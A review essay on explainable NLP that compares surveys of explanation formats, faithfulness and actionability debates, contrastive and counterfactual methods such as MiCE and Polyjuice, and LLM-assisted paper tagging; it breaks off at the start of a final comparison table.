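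The average losses were moderate, at up to 4.4% for automatic quality scores, 3.9% for faithfulness and 8.5% for human ratings. Individual models could do much worse. On e-SNLI, the Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters scored 90.0% on the hint test at full precision but only 41.8% after 4-bit compression with a technique called GPTQ. With another technique, AWQ, it scored 93.0%. (These are shares of all explanations, so they aren't comparable with the figures for DeepSeek R1, which count only switched answers.)

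This model's CC-SHAP value rose from 0.819 to 0.895 with GPTQ, on a scale from −1 to 1, so it is hard to conclude that GPTQ made its explanations less faithful. A developer using only one of the tests would have reached the opposite conclusion from one using only the other. Wang and colleagues recommend validating a compressed model's explanations for each intended use. LLM judges are a poor substitute for people here, since their ratings did not correlate significantly with human ratings.

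### Actionability and faithfulness

In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue for judging self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them.

They argue, in part, that LLMs break the assumptions behind the usual faithfulness tests. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, and that the parts of an input contribute independently. But an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can change its answer. It may also still detect a sentiment after researchers have deleted every word that expresses one. If no test is dependable, using only explanations proven to be faithful could rule out every explanation.

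Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that a faithful explanation can be too technical for anyone to act on, whereas people can judge an argument on its merits. They suggest that a medical LLM could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. A test result that the doctor had overlooked is useful no matter how the LLM came to mention it. Different LLMs could also contribute competing arguments. Researchers can measure the benefit by comparing the accuracy and speed of people's decisions with and without explanations, and by counting how often people wrongly overrule the system.

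Calderon and Reichart argue that people who use NLP models to make decisions need faithful explanations, and they share Jacovi and Goldberg's worry about plausible but unfaithful ones. They are concerned that free-text explanations are being adopted rapidly outside NLP while their reliability is disputed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also treats usefulness and faithfulness as complementary, and warns that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's failures.

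In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, random highlighting improved users' decisions only because sensible-looking highlights happened to coincide with correct predictions. If that stopped being true, users could not tell from the explanations. This is a problem even if, as a supporter of actionability could argue, the explanations were only meant to improve decisions.

Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it" and write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That claim is hard to reconcile with their medical example, in which the doctor can check the LLM's argument against the patient's records and then act on it safely, whether or not the argument reflects how the LLM works.

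Faithfulness seems to matter when the decision is about the model rather than the case. A cinema manager who reads "The review praises how the film looks" can check this against the review. A developer choosing new training data or a regulator looking for discrimination needs to know what the model relied on, which the review can't show. GPT-5.2's stated principle would have misled a regulator who wanted to know whether gender affected its choice. Herrewijnen and colleagues also propose using self-explanations to audit and debug automated decisions, with safeguards such as a verification step. For those uses, the verification step would have to test faithfulness.

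## Which user questions the formats can answer

Shen and Huang compared their twelve formats with the XAI Question Bank, which Liao, Gruen and Miller published in *Questioning the AI*.

### Building the question bank

Liao and colleagues listed the kinds of explanation that existing algorithms could produce and worked out which questions each kind could answer. They took four types of question from earlier research on devices that adapt to their surroundings: how the system works, why it gave an output, why it didn't give another one, and what it would do if something changed. They drew two more from their list: what would have to change to get a different prediction, and what could change without affecting the prediction. They also added questions about the training data, the output and the system's performance.

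Liao and colleagues next interviewed 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM. Most picked an AI product they had worked on, listed the questions its users ask, and went through cards showing the prepared questions. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the prepared categories. The researchers dropped 22 of the other 46 because they didn't apply to AI products in general (one was a request for a summary of an article). They grouped the remaining 24 into five new forms of question. The extended bank has 43 questions in seven categories.

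The number of questions in a category doesn't show how much users want the answers. "What if / How to be" is the largest category, with ten questions, but the practitioners mentioned only three user questions from it and did not rank it high. They often ranked "Why / Why not" at the top. Users tended to ask these questions after a surprising output, when they wanted to know why the system hadn't done what they expected. One practitioner complained that she could use LIME to identify an item's boot cut as the reason it would not sell, but not to find out whether a skinny cut would have made a difference.

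Demand for "what if" explanations may be low partly because few commercial products offered them, and people may not ask for something they have never seen. The evidence is also second-hand, since practitioners at a single company reported what their users ask.

### From formats to scores

Shen and Huang linked a format to a question if any paper in their collection had used that format to answer a similar question. They then added up the weights of all the linked formats, a format's weight being its share of the 218 papers. Three of the resulting scores are:

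- **Why did the system make this prediction?** Researchers had answered this with rules, tuples and graphs, feature attribution, free text and examples: 9.61 + 10.15 + 43.99 + 7.09 + 3.86 = 74.70%.
- **Why did it predict P instead of Q?** The only linked format is the trigger, a change to the input that leads to another prediction: 0.93%.
- **What would it predict if this instance changed?** The linked formats are confidence scores, examples and triggers: 1.18 + 3.86 + 0.93 = 5.97%.

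Shen and Huang treat a score as a rough estimate of the share of papers that can answer the question. They also give an average for each category:

| Category | Number of questions | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input/data | 7 | What is the sample size? | 0.55% |
| Output | 5 | How can I best use the output? | 0.77% |
| Performance | 6 | How often does the system make mistakes? | 2.03% |
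| How (global) | 4 | What is the system's overall logic? | 30.31% |
| Why / Why not | 6 | Why did it predict P instead of Q? | 45.14% |
| What if / How to be | 10 | What would it predict if this instance changed? | 15.54% |
| Others | 5 | How can we improve the system? | 11.49% |

"Why / Why not" has the highest average (45.14%), but research serves the questions in this category unevenly. Three questions score about 75%, the question about which features led to the prediction scores 43.99%, and the two "why not" questions score 0.93% each. The survey's title, "Explaining the Road Not Taken", refers to the gap in answering "why not" questions.

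### Questions about what a system cannot do

By Shen and Huang's count, nine of the 43 questions are about how a system can give particular predictions, and 16 are about what it cannot do and why. Thirteen of the 16 score below 6%. The other three score well, and one of them, about why two instances received different predictions, has the highest score in the bank (75.62%).

The survey's conclusion describes all 16 poorly answered questions as relevant to counterfactual inquiries, but the body describes only "many" of them as counterfactual. The body is right, since about ten of the 16 ask why the system gave one output instead of another, or what would happen if something changed. Others, such as "What are the limitations of the system?" and "What data is the system not using?", can be answered without imagining an alternative.

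Eighteen questions have no linked format. Shen and Huang think a system's documentation could answer eight of these, such as where the data came from and what a technical term means. They found nothing in the explanation literature that addresses the other ten well. Those ten are mostly about a system's limits, scope and usefulness, such as whether it performs well enough for a given job. Four of them are also among the 16 "cannot" questions.

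A cinema manager deciding whether to use the film classifier might care more about these ten questions than about any single review. The manager needs to test the classifier on the cinema's own reviews to find out whether it is good enough for counting favourable ones, and better explanation methods would not necessarily help.

### How much the scores can show

A score is accurate only if every paper that uses a format answers every question linked to that format. The scores are unstable because one paper is enough to create a link, and every other paper that uses the format then counts too. In a 2022 paper described below, researchers adapted feature attribution to answer "Why P instead of Q?". Including that paper in the collection would have linked feature attribution to the question and raised the question's score from 0.93% to 44.92%, even though the other feature attribution papers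 would have been no better at answering it.

Some formats are linked to questions they don't answer. Feature attribution is counted as an answer to three questions in the "What if / How to be" category, including what the system would predict if a feature changed, which highlighting doesn't show. Liao and colleagues link importance scores for a single prediction only to "why" questions, and list separate methods for showing how the prediction changes with a feature. Removing the three links to feature attribution lowers the category's average from 15.54% to 2.3%.

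Other links are missing, including the one between rules and "why not" questions. Liao and colleagues' own table lists rules that approximate the whole model as a possible answer to these questions, and Shen and Huang recommend tree-based rules for them in their conclusion. Adding the weight of rules would raise the "why not" score to 10.54%. The score also doesn't account for how many outputs a model has. If a sentiment classifier's only outputs are "positive" and "negative", "Why positive?" and "Why positive instead of negative?" are practically the same question, and ordinary highlighting gives the same answer to both.

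The two sources also differ in scope and audience. The bank covers AI systems of all kinds and, according to Shen and Huang, mainly reflects lay users, while many NLP papers serve developers or specialists such as physicians. Five of the twelve formats, with 23% of the total weight, have no link to any question. Shen and Huang suggest that probing, one of the five, has no link because researchers developed it for AI practitioners. A format can therefore be useful to its intended audience and still add nothing to the scores.

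Their direct count, which found that only three of the 218 papers focused on counterfactual explanations, is better evidence for a gap. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) independently supports this, reporting a modest amount of work on contrastive explanations in machine learning and noting that NLP researchers seldom discussed them. So the "why not" gap was real around 2020, even though 0.93% is not a dependable measure of its size.

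### Contrastive attribution

A contrastive explanation gives the reason a model produced one output, P, instead of a particular other output, Q, which philosophers call the foil. It is closely related to a counterfactual explanation, because a change to the input that turns P into Q also partly explains why the model produced P.

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example of a language model that continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why the model chose a verb ending in "-ing", but not why it chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking".

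Their remedy is to score each input word by its effect on the difference between two outputs. In the version that erases words, with *q* for the model's output score and *x* for the input, the formula is:

contrastive score of word *i* = [q(target | x) − q(target | x without i)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x without i)]

The first bracket is the ordinary score, and the second is the same calculation for the foil. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern follows Yin and Neubig's example.

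| Input word | Effect on "barking" | Effect on "crying" | Effect on "walking" | "Barking" instead of "crying" | "Barking" instead of "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | +6 | +6 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | +4 | 0 | +3 | +4 | +1 |
| stop | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | +3 |

"From" supports "barking", "crying" and "walking" equally, so it doesn't explain the choice of "barking" over either of the others. "Dog" is the main reason for "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" is the main reason for "barking" instead of "walking", since people more often want to stop a dog from doing something annoying than from walking.

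With two labels whose probabilities add up to 1, this subtraction doubles every word's score, so the highlighting looks the same. For example, deleting "handsome" from the film review lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.52 and raises that of "negative" by 0.52, which gives a contrastive score of 1.04. The method is useful for models with many possible outputs.

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive explanations on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the ungrammatical version with "herself". The word "teenagers" determines which is correct, so a good explanation should give it a high score. For the language models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally identified such words better than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. This is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because it assumes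 that the models relied on the same clue as a grammarian would.

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) presents a method that keeps only the part of a classifier's internal state that separates the predicted label from one alternative, then measures how removing a feature shifts the prediction between the two. The method handles only one alternative at a time, so a user who wants to know why a text went into one of six categories and none of the others would need five explanations.

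### MiCE: editing a text until the label changes

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) shows that the explanation for a model's answer depends on which alternative the user has in mind. In one example, someone asks where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and the model answers "the drawer". If the user wants to know why it didn't answer "on the bed", the explanation is the word "not", because deleting it from the question would produce that answer. Changing the answer to "in the laundry hamper" would instead require replacing "clean" with "dirty".

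MiCE looks for such edits automatically with the help of a second language model, the editor. Ross and colleagues first train the editor:

1. Use gradients to find the words in a training text that matter most for its label.
2. Blank out between 20% and 55% of the text, starting with those words, and put the label in front.
3. Train the editor to restore the missing words.

The editor thereby learns what wording goes with each label. To explain why the classifier labelled a film review positive, MiCE then does the following:

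1. Blank out the most important words and put "negative" in front of the review.
2. Have the editor fill the blanks in 15 different ways, and run the classifier on each version.
3. Repeat this with more or fewer blanks, looking for a small edit that changes the label.
4. If no version works, keep the three most promising ones and edit them again, for up to three rounds in total.

MiCE changed the label of all 5,000 film reviews in a test. It altered 17.3% of the words on average, compared with 25.7% when it blanked out random words and 36.9% when the editor received no labels. Multiple-choice reading questions were harder, and MiCE got the intended answer 91.5% of the time while altering 33.1% of the words.

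These edits are fairly large for explanations. In a 200-word review, 17.3% is about 35 words, and the reader can't tell which of them were necessary. The search is slow, at about 15 seconds per film review. A clear advantage over highlighting is that anyone can check the result by running the classifier on the edited text.

### Polyjuice: generating many alternatives

MiCE keeps only edits that change the label. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) argue in *Polyjuice* that edits that don't change the prediction can be just as informative. If a model labels both "It is great for kids" and "It is scary for kids" as positive, it has a problem that no label-changing edit would reveal.

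A GPT-2 model trained on pairs of similar sentences produces variations of any sentence. Users can choose from eight types of change, such as negation, deletion or a different quantity, and mark where it should go. A filter removes versions that are much less fluent than the original. Users can then run the model they want to understand on the remaining versions, which answers a "what if" question directly.

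To avoid overwhelming readers with examples, Wu and colleagues show SHAP scores with only a few variations that contradict them. In one case, a model predicted with 98.2% confidence that two questions about helping a friend with depression were duplicates. The word "friend" had a low score, but replacing it with "woman" in one question changed the prediction, while replacing "in depression", which had high scores, with "suicidal" did not.

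The variations can also expose general patterns. Wu and colleagues applied negation to 895 pairs of sentences that a model had correctly judged to show neither implication nor contradiction. Adding "not" changed the judgement to "contradiction" about 43% of the time, while replacing a word such as "a" or "the" with "no" did so 92.8% of the time. Some of these changes may be correct, but a developer can investigate why the rates differ.

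Madsen and colleagues question whether Polyjuice explains the model, because the model does not help generate the variations and is only used to select among them afterwards. Polyjuice can therefore miss the change to which the model is most sensitive if the generator never proposes it. But the model's outputs on the variations it does propose are observed facts.

### Choosing the alternative

All contrastive methods need an alternative to compare against, and users rarely state one. In an example Shen and Huang take from Jacovi and colleagues, "Why did the system choose to hire Person X?" could mean "instead of not hiring X" or "instead of hiring Person Y". X's strong CV might answer the first question but not the second, if Y's CV was equally strong.

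Ross and colleagues had MiCE use the label to which the model assigned the second-highest probability. This is convenient, but the user may have had another label in mind.

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people work out which alternative someone asking a "why" question has in mind. They gave 200 participants 15 short scenarios. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group chose what somebody who asks "Why did Sally open the window?" probably means, for example "instead of turning on the air conditioning". Other groups said what they expected to happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Answers about what could have happened matched the chosen meanings best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for prior expectations and 0.62 for closeness.

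An explanation system would therefore need to guess what the user thinks could have happened. The model's second choice may be a poor guide, particularly when the user is asking because the model made a strange mistake. Besch and Gerstenberg also tested how often four LLMs picked the most common human interpretation in 15 scenarios with three options each. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters picked it in 12 scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 10. The weakest model picked it in five, which is the average expected from random guessing.

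Liao and colleagues propose the simpler solution of letting users name the alternative and ask follow-up questions. Few systems allowed this at the time, but chatbots now make it easy.

### Counterfactuals from LLMs

More methods have become available since 2021, and Calderon and Reichart now treat counterfactuals as one of the field's seven main approaches. An LLM can also edit its own input on request, without a separate editor, but the edit may not have the predicted effect.

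*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that open models with up to 70 billion parameters often failed to edit a text so that their own prediction changed. The results depended heavily on whether the original prediction and the instructions were still in the conversation when the model judged the edited text. A fair test therefore has to present the edited text in a new conversation.

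Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* and also measured whether the edits were larger than necessary. That is normally impossible because nobody can try every possible text, so they used cases with only a few features. For example, an LLM had to predict from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Mayne and colleagues collected the model's prediction for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse any prediction.

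When simply asked for a counterfactual, the seven models usually gave one that changed the prediction but altered the input much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always reversed its prediction. But when asked how a house would have to differ for its predicted price to exceed $1.5 million, 46% of the time it described the largest house in the data, which had four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. A homeowner learns almost nothing from this answer, because a house that large would obviously have a higher predicted price.

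When models were asked for the smallest possible change, their edits were often too small to change the prediction. On the income data, the share of edits that changed it fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across all models and datasets, the models found the smallest sufficient change only 14.9% of the time. Unstable predictions don't seem to explain the failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for one model, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed with every wording.

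These models are no longer current, and stronger ones may do better, although Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that with each doubling in model size, the share of edits that changed the prediction rose by 12 percentage points. The edits stayed close to the original texts, but the study could not check whether even smaller edits would have worked.

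It also tested a prompt that told the models to identify the reasons for their prediction and then edit those parts of the text. The resulting edits were smaller and overlapped more with the phrases that people had marked as important, but they changed the prediction less often. A developer who compared the edits only with human judgements would have chosen this prompt, even though its edits explained the predictions less well.

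"What if" questions are harder still when the output is a whole text rather than a label. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, tested whether an LLM's explanation helps users predict what it will write for a related input. The explanations helped users predict news summaries, but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues suspect that this kind of test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones.

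### Do stated reasons for rejection matter?

Users can also ask an LLM directly why it rejected an option. A single paper with such an answer would link the free-text format to "Why P instead of Q?" under Shen and Huang's rule, even if the answer were false.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, devised a way to check whether the stated reason affects the model's choice. In one case, a Llama model chose from six film profiles to answer which of two films had the director who died later. It said that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. It did not switch when the added sentence was irrelevant but of similar length. The added fact did not have to be true, since the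 model's stated reason was only that the information was missing.

The results were mixed. When three models chose among four options, and only one of the two added sentences made the model switch to the rejected option, that sentence was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. There was no statistically significant difference when the same models had six options, or when Rastogi tested three other models. An irrelevant sentence also had more effect when added to the profile of the rejected option than to the profile of an option the model had not mentioned, so part of the effect is unrelated to the stated reason.

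About 32% of the reasons that cited a specific missing fact were false, because the profile contained that fact. All the models in the study were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the rate may be lower in the best current ones. Users can catch this kind of error by rereading the profile, but they would need an experiment like Rastogi's to find out whether an accurate reason affected the choice.

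## How other surveys classify the same research

Shen and Huang sorted papers by what the reader of an explanation sees. Other surveys sort them by how a method works, what access to the model it needs, or which field uses it. Their counts often differ from Shen and Huang's, and much of the difference comes from the categories rather than from changes in the research.

### Separating the technique from the display

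Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) believed that *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* was the first survey of explainable AI devoted to NLP. They searched the titles of papers at four leading conferences from 2013 to 2019 for words such as "explainability" and "transparent". Of the 107 papers they found, they kept the 50 that were about how a model arrives at its result. At least two reviewers read each paper and consulted others when they disagreed, a safeguard that Shen and Huang do not mention.

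Danilevsky and colleagues labelled each paper's explanation technique, the operation that makes the technique possible, and the visualization that the reader gets. For LIME, the technique is a surrogate model, the operation is perturbing the input, and the visualization is saliency, usually shown as highlighted words. They keep these labels separate because AI scientists typically derive the scores, while designers should ideally decide how to present them.

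| Technique | How it explains a prediction | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Scores the features that led to it | 29 |
| Surrogate model | Trains a second, usually simpler model to stand in for the original | 8 |
| Declarative induction | Produces rules, trees or programs | 7 |
| Example-driven | Presents similar texts | 3 |
| Provenance | Shows some or all of the steps that led to it | 3 |

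If the 50 papers are counted by visualization instead, 33 used saliency (all 29 on feature importance and four on surrogate models). That is 66%, compared with a weight of 44% for feature attribution in Shen and Huang's survey. Part of the gap comes from the choice of papers. Shen and Huang included studies of what a model has learned in general, and the weight of feature attribution would be about 50% without probing and projections. Danilevsky and colleagues also gave each paper only its main label, so their totals leave out any secondary formats a paper used.

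The survey classified 46 of the 50 explanations as local. This is weak evidence that global explanations were rare, because the survey excluded papers that aim to understand a model's behaviour in general. It also notes that researchers seldom describe rule-based models and decision trees as "explainable", although such models explain themselves globally. A title search for that word would miss papers about them.

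### Sorting by access to the model

Madsen and colleagues arranged methods in a grid. The rows show the form an explanation takes, from single words through counterfactuals and sentences to rules about the whole model. The columns show the information a method needs, from the model's outputs alone to its training data, its gradients or all of its weights.

The grid's columns help with choosing an explanation method. If the cinema manager rents the film classifier over the internet and sees only its outputs, the manager can rule out every method that needs gradients or weights.

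The grid's rows run roughly from concrete to abstract. Madsen and colleagues expect abstract explanations to be easier to understand but less accurate about the model. They also add a level between local and global, the class explanation, which describes one output label. For example, it could show how much the idea of visual beauty matters for the label "positive" across all reviews. They chose methods to show the field's history and variety and did not count papers, so a full row doesn't mean that a format is common.

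### Sorting explanations that people wrote

Wiegreffe and Marasović classified 65 datasets of human-written explanations, rather than explanation methods. Their tables list 24 entries for highlights, 27 for free text and 14 for structured explanations, whose writers have to follow some constraint, such as building a chain of facts or using certain phrases. Camburu and colleagues' e-SNLI appears under both highlights and free text because its workers supplied both.

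Free text makes up 42% of the entries, compared with 7% of the weight in Shen and Huang's survey. One likely reason is that, at the time, models usually needed human examples to learn to write explanations, while attribution methods did not. Ten of the 27 free-text datasets also involve images or video, and Shen and Huang's survey would mostly have left these out because it covers NLP papers.

Wiegreffe and Marasović also show that two datasets with the same format may not be comparable. In one of their examples, a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and then refuses to "waste any more words on it". Highlighting "extraordinarily horrendous" is enough to justify a negative label, but the rest of the text still shows that the review is negative. Some instructions ask annotators to highlight only enough evidence to justify the label, while others ask for all of it. If a dataset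 contains only the shorter highlight, a researcher who scores a method against it will penalize the method for also highlighting "waste", even if the model relied on that word.

### One method, many labels

Some surveys classify explanation methods by where they are used or by the type of model they explain. In *Explainability in Practice*, Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) examine what kind of explanation is needed in each of seven areas of application, including medicine, finance and human resources. They object that the standard surveys organize techniques by mechanism rather than by the setting in which someone has to decide whether to trust a technique. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) adds the language model's architecture as a criterion, since a method for models that classify text may not suit models that generate it.

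Anchors, which looks for a few words sufficient to keep a prediction the same, shows how much a method's label depends on the classification scheme. Madsen and colleagues place Anchors in their grid themselves, but the other labels below come from applying each survey's definitions.

| Survey | What it sorts on | Label for Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Huang | Format | Rule, or feature attribution if the words appear as highlighting |
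| Danilevsky and colleagues | Technique, operation and visualization | Declarative induction, through input perturbation, displayed as a rule |
| Madsen and colleagues | Communication and information needed | Input features, with access to the dataset |
| Wiegreffe and Marasović | Form of a human-written explanation | Highlight |
| Luo and colleagues | General approach | Important input features |
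| Calderon and Reichart | Paradigm and several properties | Feature attribution: local, post-hoc and usable on any model |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Area of application, then family of methods | Post-hoc |

The rule "If a review contains 'handsome' and 'drama', the model labels it positive" could also be shown as two highlighted words. Madsen and colleagues have a row for rules, but only for those that summarize some aspect of the whole model. Calderon and Reichart have no category for rules. If researchers published 20 papers on Anchors next year, one survey could report a revival of rules and another the continued dominance of feature attribution.

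### Four purposes

In their survey, revised in 2025, Calderon and Reichart begin with the reasons for explaining a model and group them into four perspectives, each with its own stakeholders (the people the explanation is for).

| Perspective | Main stakeholders | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Developers | Build better models | Finding the neurons that store a fact, then editing the fact |
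| Business | Companies, their customers and regulators | Make sound decisions, comply with the law and earn trust | Checking that a system for credit applications obeys the US law against discrimination in lending |
| Scientific | Researchers in fields such as psychology and neuroscience | Learn about people and language | Comparing a model's internal states with brain activity |
| Social | Society at large | Ensure fairness and safety | Checking whether a model reproduces prejudices in its training data |

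The perspectives overlap, since removing a gender bias may make a model both fairer and more accurate. They also require different amounts of detail. A regulator might only need to know that a model performs equally well for two groups of people, not why it made any single decision. Calderon and Reichart therefore count any approach that extracts insights into a mechanism of an NLP system as an interpretability method, including work that many people would call testing.

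Their counts, however, do not include the four perspectives. They recorded each paper's research field and used it as a proxy for the audience, treating NLP researchers as developers and everyone else as mostly non-developers. They acknowledge exceptions. For example, a hospital's software team that published in a medical journal would count as non-developers. The share of papers that serve each purpose is therefore still unknown, as it was after Shen and Huang's survey.

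### Tagging papers with a language model

Calderon and Reichart searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, with more than a hundred phrases. They kept 14,676 papers whose title or abstract contained at least one NLP term and one term related to explanation. They then used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an LLM from Google, to filter out irrelevant papers based on their titles and abstracts, which left 2,009. They also used it to label the field, the paradigm, the part of the model that the method explains, whether the method is local or global, whether it needs access to the model, and whether it uses causal reasoning. They ran the LLM three times on each paper and took the majority answer to each question.

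After looking at 20 papers, they corrected some of the LLM's answers by rule. Where the scope was "unknown", as it often was, they changed it to "local" for feature attribution and language explanations. They changed it to "global" for probing, diagnostic sets (collections of test cases for one ability or bias) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of what a model's internal components do). Their scope figures therefore partly repeat their paradigm figures. The LLM also often misclassified older models such as BERT as LLMs, so they searched the abstracts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "Llama" instead.

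One of them then tagged another 100 papers by hand. The LLM's tags matched the manual ones for paradigm in 92% of the papers, for the part of the model explained in 93%, for access in 92% and for scope in 81%. Most of the mismatches on scope involved an "unknown" tag, and without these the agreement was 92%. Of the papers that the LLM had accepted as relevant, 96% were relevant.

The 92% agreement is good enough for the large categories. It suggests that about 160 of the 2,009 papers would have the wrong paradigm, which is too few to change feature attribution's position as the largest category, with 491 papers in NLP alone. But these errors could badly distort the count for counterfactuals, which have only 47 papers. Calderon and Reichart also do not report how many relevant papers were among the 12,667 that the LLM rejected. Because only one person tagged the sample, nobody knows how often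 two experts would have disagreed.

Taking the majority of three Gemini answers offers limited protection against errors, because if Gemini usually misreads a term, the majority answer will usually be wrong too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which used LLMs to help annotate 186 claims from 50 papers, treats agreement between LLMs as a check on consistency and not a guarantee of validity, because the models learned from the same literature. Three answers from one model are even less independent.

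Abstracts also omit some methods. A paper that mainly uses feature attribution but tries counterfactuals in a later experiment may mention only feature attribution. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), which examines how researchers evaluate computer-generated text, had LLMs read the full text of 14,171 papers and quote passages as evidence for their answers, so a person can check each tag against the quotation. Manual tagging is still possible for collections of a few hundred papers. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) annotated 556 papers by hand for a study of influence. They found that work on interpreting and analysing NLP models is well cited outside its own subfield.

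### What changed between 2015 and 2024

Calderon and Reichart report that, within NLP, feature attribution fell from about 45% of papers in 2017 to about 30% in 2024, while language explanations rose from about 10% to 25%. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers, because the yearly number of publications has doubled since LLMs arrived.

LLMs seem to be the main cause of the shift. They appeared in 2.5% of NLP explanation papers in 2022 and 66.7% in 2024. The table compares papers from 2023 and 2024 that used LLMs with those that did not. Each column covers all the papers in its group, but the table omits some smaller paradigms.

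| Paradigm | NLP, without LLMs | NLP, with LLMs | Other fields, without LLMs | Other fields, with LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 37.4% | 19.4% | 41.9% | 24.3% |
| LIME and SHAP | 6.3% | 3.3% | 17.5% | 4.3% |
| Language explanations | 10.9% | 30.8% | 6.2% | 48.7% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 10.6% | 15.2% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Probing | 11.4% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| Counterfactuals | 3.4% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

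All these papers come from the same two years, so a gradual change in taste can't explain much of the difference between the columns. Calderon and Reichart attribute the 48.7% figure to convenience, since asking an LLM for a reason takes no technical skill. But their category is broad enough to include chain of thought, so it may contain papers in which researchers asked for reasoning mainly to get better answers.

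Some approaches that Calderon and Reichart recommend remained uncommon. Only about 2% of the papers explained outputs in terms of concepts, although a few concepts are easier to understand than scores for hundreds of words. Methods based on causal reasoning, which they consider essential for faithfulness, made up 5.2% of the papers in NLP and 1.9% elsewhere. The real share could be somewhat higher, because the LLM counted a method as causal only if the abstract mentioned causal reasoning.

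The research fields also differ in the scope of their explanations. In healthcare, 66.5% of the papers used local explanations, compared with 25% in neuroscience. This fits Calderon and Reichart's view of what patients, therapists and scientists need. But 64% of the neuroscience papers used probing, which the correction rule marks as global whenever the LLM was unsure. The difference in scope may therefore mostly reflect how common probing is in neuroscience.

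### Why other fields rarely study model internals

Mechanistic interpretability accounts for 167 of the 1,495 papers in NLP (11.2%) but only 9 of the 514 in other fields (1.8%). Calderon and Reichart suggest that non-developers care about how the input affects the output and have little need to understand the model's internal components. A developer can try to repair a faulty component, but a physician using the model can only accept or reject its output.

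They also point to the convenient software for LIME and SHAP, and for clustering, which groups texts that the model treats as similar. LIME and SHAP account for 9.6% of the papers outside NLP and 4.3% of those within it, and clustering accounts for 9.7% and 2.3%.

Neither explanation is based on asking the researchers, but Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, and the answers support the point about software. 52.9% said they chose a specific method for its ease of use or good documentation, 47.1% for its popularity, and only 29.4% because of rigorous research. Most respondents were academics, and about two thirds worked in computer science or related fields, so they may not be typical of physicians or economists.

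Other fields do study the internals of language models when these are relevant to their own questions. Neuroscientists, for example, are interested in the representations inside these models because they can compare them with brain recordings.

The gap may also exist partly because users of a commercial LLM usually can't see its internal states, even if they're interested in them. Calderon and Reichart also merged computer science with NLP, which could exaggerate the gap. For example, a computer scientist's paper on the neurons of a medical model might count towards NLP even if it was intended for physicians.

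### Counts from 2026

Moshkovitz and colleagues extended the counts in an ICML paper. They collected 617 explainability papers from six machine learning conferences held between 2023 and 2025, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. They used the LLM only to record what a paper claims, such as that it tests faithfulness, because they don't trust it to judge whether the test is any good. They checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). Because the sample is so small, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 70%.

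A paper could belong to several categories. Concept-based explanations were the most common, at 31%, followed by mechanistic interpretability at 19% and feature attribution at 18%. Only 26% of the papers had applications in NLP, compared with 46% in computer vision, so these figures are weak evidence about explainable NLP.

Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise on papers from ACL 2025, a leading NLP conference. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 26.8% of papers, concept-based explanations for 25.0% and feature attribution for only 8.9%. They report 108 relevant papers, but these percentages are all multiples of 1/56 and so appear to be based on only 56 papers, in which case 8.9% would be five papers.

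They did not ask about free-text explanations or counterfactuals, so their survey can't show whether the growth of language explanations continued. They may also have missed relevant work because they searched abstracts for forms of "explainable" and "interpretable", and a paper on whether chains of thought are faithful might use neither word.

### Change over time or a change of definition?

The table sets the NLP counts side by side.

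| | Shen and Huang, 2015–20 | Calderon and Reichart, NLP papers, 2015–24 | Moshkovitz and colleagues, ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
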